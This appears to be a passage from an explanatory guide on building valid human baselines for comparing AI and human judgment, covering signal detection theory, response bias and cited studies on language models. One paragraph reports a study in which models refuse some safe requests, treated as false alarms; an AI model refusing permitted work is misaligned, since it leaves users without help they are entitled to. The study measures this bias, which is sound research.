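# Designing valid human baselines for comparing AI and human judgment

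## What a human baseline is and what can go wrong with it

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a task, used for comparison with an AI system. Evaluators need one because most test scores have no natural scale. A model that answers 10% of the questions on a new benchmark correctly may have done badly or very well, and the usual way to find out is to give people the same questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends human baselines for this reason and adds that they should themselves be statistically robust. The network is a body of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union. A baseline can also inform the decision whether to give a machine a task that people do now, such as screening messages.

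Researchers often take less care over the human side of the comparison than the machine side. Cowley, Natter and colleagues complained in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) that studies may omit the number and expertise of their participants. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that researchers have been very sceptical about what artificial systems can do, but have rarely applied that scepticism to how they choose and score the human equivalent.

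An evaluator also can't assume that people would get everything right. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) drew 30 items from each of nine well-known benchmarks, on matters such as irony, moral judgment and social situations, and showed them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. When asked to tell supportive from unsupportive language, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the gap may come from the format, since participants moved sliders where the benchmarks offer a choice of answers. Still, a model that scored 80% on such items would outperform people only at matching labels that many people reject. Ying and colleagues therefore distinguish human-level performance, meaning equal accuracy, from human-like performance, meaning similar errors, similar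 uncertainty and a similar spread of answers. A baseline that consists of accuracy scores supports only claims about human-level performance.

### Which people the system has beaten

"Better than humans" can mean that a system beats a typical person, a trained expert, the best expert alive, or the pooled answers of a group. The same data can support some of these claims but not others.

In a 2025 competition at MIT, for example, eight teams of strong mathematics students and subject experts, about forty people in all, had four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 questions from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the questions, and 19% on average, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, which newer models have long since overtaken, solved 22%. Counting a question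 as solved if any team solved it raises the human score to 35%. The model therefore beat the average team but lost to the best team and, by a wider margin, to the eight teams combined. None of these figures describes a typical person, who would presumably have scored close to zero.

How the results are scored and interpreted matters as much as the choice of group. On 23 questions, the model's lead over the average team was less than one question, and Epoch AI called the two roughly on par. The pooled figure overstates human performance because it gives people eight attempts at each question and the model one. The average understates it because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced fields. Epoch AI also reweighted the results for difficulty to estimate human performance on the whole benchmark, which gave a range of 30% to 52%. The same reweighting would have given the model about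 37%, nearly double the 19% it actually scored on the full set, so Epoch AI doubted the adjustment. A baseline applies to the questions people answered, and extending it to other questions requires assumptions that may fail.

Claims about the best expert come mostly from games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Kasparov objected that he had not been able to study Deep Blue's earlier games, and that he needed rest and the machine did not. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews contests of this sort and concludes that no game allows a completely fair comparison. Its argument is against inferring human-level intelligence from winning a game, and does not undermine the narrower claim that Deep Blue won that match under tournament rules.

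### One small study and four ways to spoil it

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model is better than people at spotting machine-written text. They collect 100 messages, 50 written by people and 50 by an AI system. Each message is an item. Each judgment of an item by one judge is a trial, so if 20 people judge every message, they produce 2,000 trials on 100 items.

The evaluators could use a single-item test, in which they show the judge one message at a time and ask, "Did an AI write this?" They could instead use a forced-choice test, in which they show two messages, one by a person and one by an AI, and ask the judge to pick the AI-written one. Either way, they can measure accuracy, the share of right answers. They can also collect a confidence rating, such as "80% sure that an AI wrote this", to separate a hunch from near certainty. Ratings need careful wording, because a 50 on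 a single slider could mean "moderately supportive" or "no idea". For this reason, Ying and colleagues had people rate, for instance, how supportive a remark was on one scale and how confident they were in that rating on another.

Four faults can spoil the study.

The evaluators might score people and the model by different measures. For example, they might mark people on the accuracy of their yes-or-no answers, but have the model rate each message from 0 to 100 and mark it on how often it rates an AI-written message above a human-written one. A model that rated every message above 90 could get a perfect score by rating all the AI-written messages higher than the human-written ones, but if it had to answer yes or no with a cut-off of 50, it would call all 100 messages AI-written.

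Researchers might show the messages one at a time even though people and the model differ in how readily they answer "yes, this is AI-written". If people hesitate to accuse a writer of using AI and the model has no similar bias against answering "yes", the two can be equally good at telling the messages apart but have different accuracies. Showing the messages in pairs largely removes this difference, because one message in each pair has to be the AI's.

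Evaluators might ignore response bias, the tendency to give one answer more often than the other regardless of the item. Suppose a test asks whether each of 100 messages was written by AI, and 50 of them were. A model that answers "yes" to 90 messages could correctly identify 48 of the AI-written ones, while the average person identifies 35. But the model would also mislabel 42 of the 50 human-written messages. If the average person mislabels only 15, people classify 70 messages correctly overall and the model 56. A test that shows one item at a time can still be valid despite this bias if evaluators record correct identifications and false alarms separately. They can then use signal detection theory to measure ability (sensitivity, or d′) separately from bias (the criterion).

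Researchers might also run too few trials. If one person judges 14 of 20 messages correctly and the model judges 16 correctly, they differ by only two messages, and another 20 could easily reverse the result.

The phrase "single-stimulus test" can mean two different things. It can mean that the judge sees one item at a time over a long series, as in the single-item test above, or that the whole experiment uses only one item, as when 500 people all judge the same AI-written email. Those 500 trials give a precise answer about that email, but the email may be unusually clumsy or unusually good, and adding more judges won't show which. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore treats repeated trials and varied items as separate needs. Repeating trials reduces the noise on each item, and varying the items keeps a few unusual ones from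 skewing the result.

In the study by Ying and colleagues, a benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. This item alone would cast doubt on only one label, so the case against the benchmarks depends on the other 269 items.

### Competence, performance and "species-fair" tests

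If the evaluators avoid all four faults and the model still does worse than people, it may lack the ability, or something about the test may have kept the ability from showing. Cognitive scientists describe this using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

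In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected the distinction. He takes his model from the study of infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When experimenters show them an object that seems to float, they stare at it for longer, apparently surprised. A comparison that works around such constraints is "species-fair", and Firestone describes three ways to make one, each with a case from machine vision.

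Researchers can give the machine human limits. Adversarial images have alterations too small for people to notice, but they can make an image classifier label a cat as a dog. Elsayed and colleagues built alterations that still worked after passing through a model of the human retina, and these also fooled people who saw the pictures briefly. Many had taken classifiers' mistakes on adversarial images as proof that machine vision is fundamentally different from human vision.

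Researchers can also give people the same limits as the machine. Some classifiers must choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why they call a pattern of visual noise a "crossword puzzle". Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, and people picked the machine's answer more often than they would have by chance.

Researchers can also adapt the task separately to people and machines. People can recognise an object from a small cropped patch of an image, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Neural networks had seemed to decline gradually, but they were tested on patches taken from experiments on people. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) chose patches to suit the network instead, and its accuracy dropped just as sharply. They warn more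 generally that a human reference point can bias how researchers interpret such experiments.

### When an allowance becomes an excuse

Making allowances for flaws in a test becomes a problem if evaluators can explain every failure that way, because then no result can count against the AI.

Firestone responds with a case in which constraints on the machines did not explain their failure. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to decide whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. Blurred vision could not explain the result, the networks and the people had the same two answers to choose from, and ducklings and pigeons manage similar tasks. On one version of the task, people needed about six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone concluded that the difference was real for networks of that design.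 His method can therefore be tested, because if a constraint explains a poor score, removing the constraint should raise the score.

Allowances are harder to handle in language tests, because they may change the measure itself. Dentella and colleagues had three language models judge whether sentences were grammatical and found that they performed almost at chance. Hu and colleagues instead measured the probabilities that the models assigned to sentences, and found that these agreed well with human judgments. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answered that holding people and models to different standards overestimates what AI can do. This is a strong objection for human baselines, because nobody can read such probabilities out of a person, so only the models can be scored with the more generous measure.

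Some linguists go further and deny that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, quote Roni Katzir's claim that when these models fail "it is their competence that is at fault". The argument is that a person can untangle a long nested sentence with more time and a model cannot. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) makes the same case. Hu and Levy reply that a model's probabilities can stand for its competence and its answers to prompts for its performance. Newer systems also weaken the premise that extra time doesn't help models. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, cite reasoning models that do better on hard mathematics and science questions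 when they can write out more intermediate steps. That evidence doesn't establish whether extra time helps with nested sentences, but it does undermine the general claim that models can't benefit from it.

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf distinguish anthropomorphic bias, which is crediting a model with human abilities without good reason, from anthropocentric bias, which is holding it to human standards without good reason. They describe two neglected forms of anthropocentric bias. "Auxiliary oversight" is overlooking the possibility that a model failed because of an extra demand in the task, too little computation, or interference from another process inside the network, rather than because it lacked the ability. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is dismissing a model's success because the model achieved it in a way that people do not.

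Their clearest example of auxiliary oversight concerns elicitation, meaning the instructions, examples, prompts and practice that bring out a judge's best performance. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

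Other cases are unresolved. Models solve letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" about as well as people, but do worse when experimenters shuffle the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues blamed the counting that a shuffled alphabet requires. Under Millière and Rathkopf's test, it is legitimate to allow for an extra demand if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. This test only works if the evaluators define the ability before they see the scores, because a definition chosen afterwards can be made to excuse any failure.

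Researchers also make allowances for people, usually without noticing. Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean measuring other minds against an inflated picture of our own. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives the example of expecting near-perfect accuracy from a network before crediting it with grammar, while excusing the mistakes that people make. Some differences instead put people at a disadvantage. As Cowley and colleagues observe, an algorithm does not tire, while a person may well be tired by the ninetieth message.

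How much allowance to make depends on the claim. If a company will run the model with one fixed prompt, only its performance with that prompt matters. If the worry is what a determined user could get the model to do, evaluators have to look for its best performance. For comparisons between models, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sensibly says that prompts and settings may differ with the purpose, but the scoring should always be the same. The same rule applies when comparing models with people. Each side can have the instructions and practice that suit it, as long as evaluators score both sets of answers in the same way.

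## Signal detection theory: separating ability from response bias

Signal detection theory is a method for analysing decisions that people or machines make from uncertain evidence. It grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, and researchers have since applied it to hearing, memory, baggage screening and medical images. For human baselines, its main use is to split the result of a single-item test into two numbers, one for how well a judge tells the two kinds of item apart and one for how readily the judge says "yes".

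An accuracy score mixes ability with response bias. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a language model uses a software tool when it should and not otherwise. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on examples that need the tool and examples that don't), at 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and Phi-3.5-mini used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The models could tell the two kinds of example apart about equally well, but the accuracy scores don't show that gemma-2-9b needed to use the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

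### Two distributions and a criterion

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with the example of deciding whether someone is walking towards you on a foggy night, when you hear something like footsteps and half see a shape. The theory assumes that you combine these clues into a single number, the strength of the evidence. This number is usually higher when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next, so an empty street sometimes produces stronger evidence than an occupied one.

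The same description fits a judge deciding whether an AI wrote a message. Each message gives the judge some amount of evidence for "AI". AI-written messages give more on average, but the amounts overlap because some people write stiffly and some AI-written messages are casual. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence from each kind of message follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the two curves have the same spread (the equal-variance assumption).

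Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in units of their shared standard deviation. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the judge can only guess. If it is 4, they barely overlap.

The judge also needs a criterion, a level of evidence above which the answer is "yes". The hit rate, H, is the proportion of the AI-written curve above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the proportion of the human-written curve above it. Lowering the criterion raises both rates. A judge can get more hits without more false alarms only if the curves move further apart.

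To turn this into formulas, put zero halfway between the two peaks. The AI-written curve is then centred on d′/2, the human-written curve on −d′/2, and the criterion sits at some point c. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The two rates are then as follows, in the form that *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses for a memory test:

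H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

An evaluator knows H and F and wants d′ and c, so the calculation has to run backwards. The function z does this. It takes a proportion and returns the point on the standard normal curve that has that proportion below it. For example, z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1, z(.16) is about −1 and z(.98) is about 2.05. Most spreadsheets offer it as NORM.S.INV. Applying z to both lines gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c:

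d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A c of zero is neutral, a negative c is a lean towards "yes" and a positive c is a lean towards "no".

Definitions vary, so readers should check them before comparing published figures. Landy measures the criterion from the peak of the non-target curve rather than from the midpoint between the two curves, so subtracting d′/2 gives the c used here. In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate alone, which a doctor could raise to 100% by giving every patient a positive diagnosis.

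### When the less accurate judge discriminates better

Suppose the evaluators from the previous section collect 100 AI-written and 100 human-written messages. A person correctly identifies 80 of the AI-written messages but mislabels 20 of the human-written ones as AI-written. A model correctly identifies 98 of the AI-written messages but mislabels 45 of the human-written ones. The person is more accurate, with 160 of the 200 messages labeled correctly (80%), compared with 153 (76.5%) for the model.

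For the person, z(.80) is 0.84 and z(.20) is −0.84. So d′ = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and c = 0.

For the model, z(.98) is 2.05 and z(.45) is −0.13. So d′ = 2.05 + 0.13 = 2.18 and c = −½(2.05 − 0.13) = −0.96.

The model therefore separates the two kinds of message better than the person does, but is less accurate because it answers "yes" too readily. At a neutral criterion (c = 0), the hit rate is Φ(d′/2) and the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of item. For the model, this would be Φ(1.09), or about 86%, so its bias towards "yes" lowers its accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

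| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .80 | .98 |
| False-alarm rate | .20 | .45 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 76.5% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 2.18 |
| c | 0 | −0.96 |
| Accuracy at a neutral criterion | 80% | 86% |
| Hit rate at a false-alarm rate of .20 | .80 | .91 |
| Area under the ROC curve | .88 | .94 |

Correcting for bias doesn't always reverse the ranking. The model in the previous section that answered "yes" to 90 of 100 messages has a d′ of 0.76, against 1.05 for the average person, so the person is still the better judge. But the model's bias exaggerates the accuracy gap, because the model would score about 65% at a neutral criterion instead of 56%.

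### The ROC curve and its link to forced choice

One pair of rates shows how a judge performs at one criterion. If the judge works at many criteria in turn, from very strict to very lax, and an evaluator plots each hit rate against its false-alarm rate, the points trace the ROC curve. (The initials stand for "receiver operating characteristic".) Under the equal-variance assumption, its equation is

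H = Φ[z(F) + d′]

A judge who can only guess is always on the diagonal, where the hit rate equals the false alarm rate. As d′ increases, the curve bulges towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is 1 and the false alarm rate is 0. Sensitivity determines which curve a judge is on, and the criterion determines the judge's position on it, called the operating point.

The equation lets an evaluator compare the two judges at the same false-alarm rate. If the model were strict enough to mislabel only 20 of the 100 human-written messages, as the person does, it should still catch about 91 of the 100 AI-written messages, compared with the person's 80.

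Confidence ratings let an evaluator get several points on the curve from one run of the test, without retesting the judge at each criterion. Suppose the judge rates each message from 1 ("sure that a person wrote it") to 5 ("sure that an AI wrote it"). The evaluator first counts only the 5s as "yes", then the 4s and 5s, then everything from 3 up, and finally everything from 2 up, which gives four points on the curve.

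AUC, the area under the ROC curve, summarizes the whole curve in one number, from .5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. It equals the chance that a random target item gives more evidence than a random non-target item. Landy calls this fact useful and "fairly unobvious", but the proof is short. If the criterion is set exactly at the evidence given by one AI-written message, the share of human-written messages below it is the chance that this message gives more evidence than a random human-written one. The same message adds a thin horizontal strip to the area under the curve, and the strip's width is that share. The strips for all the AI-written messages are equally tall and their heights add up to 1, so their total area is the average of these chances, which is the chance that a random AI-written message gives more evidence than a random human-written one.

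AUC is therefore also the accuracy of an unbiased judge on a forced-choice test, because such a judge picks whichever of the two items gives more evidence. This holds for curves of any shape. If the evidence is also normal with equal spread, the difference between the two items has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent quantities add up. So

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

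When shown pairs of messages, the person should pick the AI-written one 88% of the time (Φ(1.19) = .88) and the model 94% of the time (Φ(1.54) = .94).

Leaving out the √2 can reverse a comparison when one side takes a single-item test and the other a forced-choice test. In the forced-choice test, an evaluator can count "the first one" as a "yes", treat pairs where the AI-written message comes first as targets, and calculate z(H) − z(F) as usual. For the person, H is .88 and F is .12, which gives 2.38, although the same person had a d′ of 1.68 on single items. The result is too large by a factor of √2 because two messages carry more information than one. Dividing 2.38 by √2 gives the single-item d′ of 1.68. If the model was tested on single messages, an evaluator who forgot to divide would compare the person's 2.38 with the model's 2.18 and wrongly conclude that the person discriminates better.

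Forced choice also doesn't remove every bias. People often favour one position, such as the second item, which lowers their accuracy below their AUC. An evaluator who records hits and false alarms separately for the two orders can correct for this as they would for a bias towards "yes".

### The best criterion depends on base rates and costs

The model in the example leans heavily towards "yes", but that isn't necessarily a mistake. If missing an AI-written message does much more harm than wrongly suspecting a person, a careful judge should say "yes" on weak evidence. If AI-written messages are rare, a careful judge should demand strong evidence, because otherwise most accusations will be false. Landy derives the criterion that gives the best average result. Measured from the midpoint, it is

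best c = (1/d′) × ln[(share of non-targets ÷ share of targets) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and the cost of an error is how much worse it is than the right answer on the same item. When the two kinds of item are equally common and the two errors equally bad, both ratios are 1, the logarithm is 0, and the neutral criterion is best. This is the situation that a plain accuracy score takes for granted.

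With the model's d′ of 2.18 and equal numbers of each kind of message, a c of −0.96 would be the best criterion if a miss were about eight times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 8, the model's 2 misses and 45 false alarms total 61. At a neutral criterion, it would make about 14 errors of each kind, for a total of roughly 125. The person's errors total 180. But if only one message in twenty were AI-written, the model's best criterion with the same weights would be about +0.40, and its lean towards "yes" would be a serious fault.

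Airport screeners and radiologists have reason to set a low criterion, because missing a bomb or tumour is terrible, but also reason to set a high one, because bombs and tumours are rare. When experimenters change the base rate or the payoffs, people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, and they do especially badly when targets are very rare or very common.

Language models can adjust too little or too much when told how common AI texts are. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked small open models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, and told them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% should shift a judge's log-odds for "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, on every text. Six base models, not yet trained as assistants, shifted by only 6% to 51% of this amount. After that training, five of the six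 shifted too far, by 1.3 to 3.9 times this amount. Some of the overshoot may arise only because the trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. A change of wording also roughly halved the shift in one of them. Laubrock treats 2.77 as a reference point rather than a standard that every sensible judge must meet.

If evaluators don't state the base rate and how serious each type of error is, each judge has to guess, and a difference in c may reflect only different guesses. Evaluators should give people and models the same information and decide whether they are testing sensitivity alone or also the choice of criterion. If a company will use the model with its current criterion, the 45 false accusations matter however good d′ is, but d′ matters more if the company can adjust the criterion.

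### Rates of 0 and 1

The formulas break down when a judge makes no errors of one kind, because z(1) is infinite and z(0) is minus infinity. This happens often with strong judges and short tests. A common remedy is the correction that Hautus proposed in 1995, which adds half a trial to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), whether or not any of them is zero:

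corrected H = (hits + ½) ÷ (target trials + 1)

corrected F = (false alarms + ½) ÷ (non-target trials + 1)

In Landy's example, an observer has 47 hits in 60 target trials and 21 false alarms in 60 non-target trials. The raw d′ is 1.17 and the corrected d′ is 1.15, so the correction hardly matters here. Some researchers correct only a rate that is 0 or 1, but this biases the estimate more than correcting both rates.

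When scores are perfect, the corrected d′ depends mostly on the length of the test. A judge who makes no errors on 20 targets and 20 non-targets gets a d′ of 3.96, while one who makes no errors on 100 of each gets 5.16. This difference doesn't show that the second judge is better, so comparing near-perfect scores requires giving both judges the same number of items, and preferably harder ones.

At high values, d′ also exaggerates small differences in accuracy. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a language model's recognition memory with published estimates for people. In the easier condition, d′ was about 4.1 for the model and 3.92 for people, which at a neutral criterion correspond to accuracies of about 98.0% and 97.5%. In the harder condition, d′ was about 3.1 for the model and 2.45 for people, or roughly 94% and 89%, a difference someone might notice.

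### Do bias manipulations leave sensitivity alone?

This analysis depends on sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) being separate. If they are, anything that only makes a judge more willing to say "yes" should change c but not d′. Researchers have tested this on language models in several ways.

Laubrock's experiment is the most relevant to the running example because the models judged whether an AI had written a text. The stated share of AI texts should affect the models' willingness to answer "AI" but not their ability to tell the texts apart. Laubrock tested each base model and its trained version on three collections of texts, with the answer options in both orders, for a total of 72 comparisons. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. The criterion moved in 48 of the 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly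 every text the same answer whatever the stated share, which left no room for c to move.

The separation wasn't perfect. The change in d′ was statistically significant in 28 of the 72 comparisons, although it had no consistent direction. The cleanest evidence comes from the 14 comparisons in which the model's answers varied enough under every condition. In these, c moved reliably in all 14 and d′ in 3, by 0.10 on average. Swapping the order of the answer options ("human or AI", "AI or human") moved c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16. A d′ difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between a person and a model is therefore weak evidence of a difference in ability if it comes from a single prompt.

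Laubrock treated the probabilities that a model assigned to the two answers as a graded rating, calculated the AUC, and reversed the formula above to get d′ = √2 × z(AUC). This works even when a model always gives the same answer. The d′ values were often negative, which means that the models rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A biased criterion can't produce that result, because it affects all texts alike.

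In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before a conversation). They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. Average d′ ranged from 2.25 to 2.46, and the prompts that raised it differed from model to model.

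The title of that study makes the contrast sound larger than it is. The prompts moved d′ by up to 0.21 standard deviations and c by up to 0.25. The shift in c stands out because it was consistent and because evaluators can estimate c more precisely than d′ from the same data. The study also tested the three most capable models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result rests mainly on ten open-weight models, which it tested on 850.

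Researchers can also shift a model's criterion by changing its internal activity. Dong and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal activity that made them more likely to act, and strengthened it. This raised one 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's tool use from 37% to 55% of the When2Call examples and lowered its c from +0.39 to −0.13. They then trained four models to imitate their own altered versions, which shifted the criterion permanently without a significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had been too cautious and fell in those that had already acted too readily.

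Dong and colleagues also show that c can reflect a preference for a particular word as well as caution. Most of the models they tested leaned towards "No" when asked whether using a tool was wise. But when they reversed the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), four of 16 models turned out mainly to prefer the word "No". The other twelve were cautious about acting under either wording. Evaluators who want to interpret c as caution should ask both models and people the question both ways.

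### Where temperature breaks the analogy

Temperature controls how often a language model picks less likely words. Raising it flattens the model's probabilities without changing the calculations behind them, so it appears to change only the criterion. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, preregistered that prediction and tested it on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The models answered factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. The evidence was the average log-probability that a model gave to the words of its own answer, with right answers as targets and wrong answers as non-targets.

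The criterion moved as predicted, but sensitivity changed too. Cacioli had allowed for a change in AUC of at most .016, but AUC rose by between .071 and .146 from the lowest temperature to the highest, while accuracy fell. On trivia questions, for example, one model's AUC rose from .751 to .857 while its accuracy fell from 59% to 34%.

Temperature changes a model's answer as well as its confidence in it. When an experimenter pays a person more for each hit, the picture on the screen stays the same, but a model run at a higher temperature may write a different answer, which changes the item being judged. The higher temperatures also spread out the log-probabilities, which pushed those of right and wrong answers further apart even though the models hadn't learned anything.

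Cacioli also tried system prompts that asked for boldness or caution. The cautious prompt moved the criterion by only 0.01 to 0.11, but it lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. A prompt meant only to shift the criterion can therefore make a model worse at the task.

These results don't transfer directly to a test with fixed items. *How to measure metacognition* separates judgments about the world ("was there a signal?") from judgments about one's own answers ("was I right?"), and Cacioli's study concerns the second kind. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) adds that ordinary question answering has no trials without a signal, so the usual meanings of hit and false alarm don't apply. In the message study, the evaluators fix the messages in advance, so a higher temperature can't change who wrote them. It could still change how a model reasons before it answers, so evaluators should choose one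 temperature in advance and report it.

### When d′ misleads

Equal variance is the assumption most likely to fail. Researchers can check it by plotting z(H) against z(F) for several criteria. If the assumption holds, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. The slope equals the standard deviation of the evidence from non-targets divided by that of the evidence from targets, so it is below 1 when the evidence from targets varies more. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions. They were mostly between 0.5 and 0.65 for the two models trained to follow instructions and around 0.8 for the base model. The slope in human recognition memory is also usually about 0.8.

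When the spreads differ, d′ depends on the criterion. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, describe a judge whose true sensitivity is 1.18 and for whom targets vary 1.5 times as much as non-targets. Calculated from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates, d′ would be 1.33 if the judge was strict and 0.67 if the judge was lax. For a weaker judge, whose true sensitivity is 0.39, d′ could be 0, the same as for a judge who was guessing.

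The measure of true sensitivity here is d_a, which divides the distance between the two peaks by an average of the two spreads:

d_a = μ ÷ √[(1 + σ²)/2]

Here μ is the distance between the peaks and σ is the spread of the targets, both in units of the non-target spread. When σ is 1, d_a equals d′. Across 11 datasets from people who looked for faint patterns or letters, Miyoshi and colleagues found an average d′ of 1.85, 29% higher than d_a calculated from confidence ratings and 36% higher than d_a calculated from response times. The error was larger for people with stricter criteria, so it can distort a comparison between a cautious person and a model that tends to answer "yes".

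The rank reversal in the worked example depends on how much the evidence varies for AI-written messages compared with human-written ones. If it varies 1.5 times as much for both judges, the same hit and false-alarm rates give a d_a of 2.52 for the model and 1.65 for the person, so the model's lead grows. But AI-written messages could plausibly be more alike than human-written ones. If their evidence varies only half as much, d_a is 1.46 for the model and 1.60 for the person, so the person is the better judge. One pair of rates per judge can't distinguish these cases, but confidence ratings can, because they supply more points on the curve.

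For people, response times can replace confidence ratings and are easier to collect. Miyoshi and colleagues treated a fast "yes" as stronger evidence than a slow one and got values of d_a within about 5% of those from confidence ratings. They also point out that unequal spreads largely cancel when judges compare two items directly. So if humans and the AI take different tests, one single-item and the other forced-choice, dividing by √2 may not be enough to make the results comparable.

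Two judges with the same AUC can have different hit rates at a given false-alarm rate. Suppose both have an AUC of about .80, but one judge's evidence varies equally for targets and non-targets, while the other's varies 1.5 times as much for targets as for non-targets. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the equal-spread judge catches about 13% of the targets and the other catches 29%. At a rate of 50%, the equal-spread judge does slightly better, at 88% against 84%. The two ROC curves cross, so neither judge is better in general. An evaluator who knows the tolerable false-alarm rate should compare hit rates at that rate.

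Landy describes a rival threshold model, in which an item either triggers detection or doesn't, rather than providing graded evidence. Judges sometimes override the result by guessing. The ROC curve then consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner. If both judges in the worked example operated at the corner, the areas under their curves would equal their accuracies on the test, .80 for the person and .765 for the model, and accuracy would have ranked them correctly. Using accuracy instead of d′ therefore also requires an assumption about how judges decide. Confidence ratings can also help test that assumption, because a smooth ROC curve is evidence against the threshold model.

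Finally, the formulas work only for two kinds of item and two answers. Suppose judges can choose between "a person wrote it", "an AI wrote it" and "a person wrote it and an AI edited it". Calculating one d′ for detecting AI writing and another for detecting AI editing could then give wrong results. In *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects*, Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues (2013) explain why separate yes-or-no analyses fail in experiments where a target can appear in one of several places or not at all. Such analyses can't account for a judge who notices a target but reports the wrong place, or for evidence that exceeds two criteria at once. In the researchers' simulations, ignoring the judge's preference for certain answers gave systematically wrong sensitivities. The researchers instead estimate a sensitivity and a criterion for every place together,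 from the full table of answers.

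## Experiments that show one item at a time

A content moderator judges each post on its own, and many other judgments at work are like this. Single-item tests reproduce this situation, so they are a natural choice for comparing people with AI systems. But response bias can distort accuracy scores on these tests, as researchers found when they tested language models on grammar and social understanding.

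### The dispute over grammar

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked 80 people and three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. The models were two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and an early ChatGPT. Ten sentences tested each of eight grammatical phenomena, and half of the 80 sentences broke a rule. Some of the ungrammatical sentences are hard to spot, such as "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did".

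The models were right 57% of the time and answered "yes" 74.7% of the time. People did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and far better on the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were biased towards "yes" and insensitive to grammatical violations.

Signal detection theory can separate these two claims. Because half the sentences were grammatical, a model's accuracy (A) and its share of "yes" answers (Y) determine its hit rate and false-alarm rate:

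H = Y + A − ½

F = Y − A + ½

The published figures then give the following values, with all the sentences pooled.

| | davinci2 | davinci3 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers | 60.0% | 89.1% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 59.0% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
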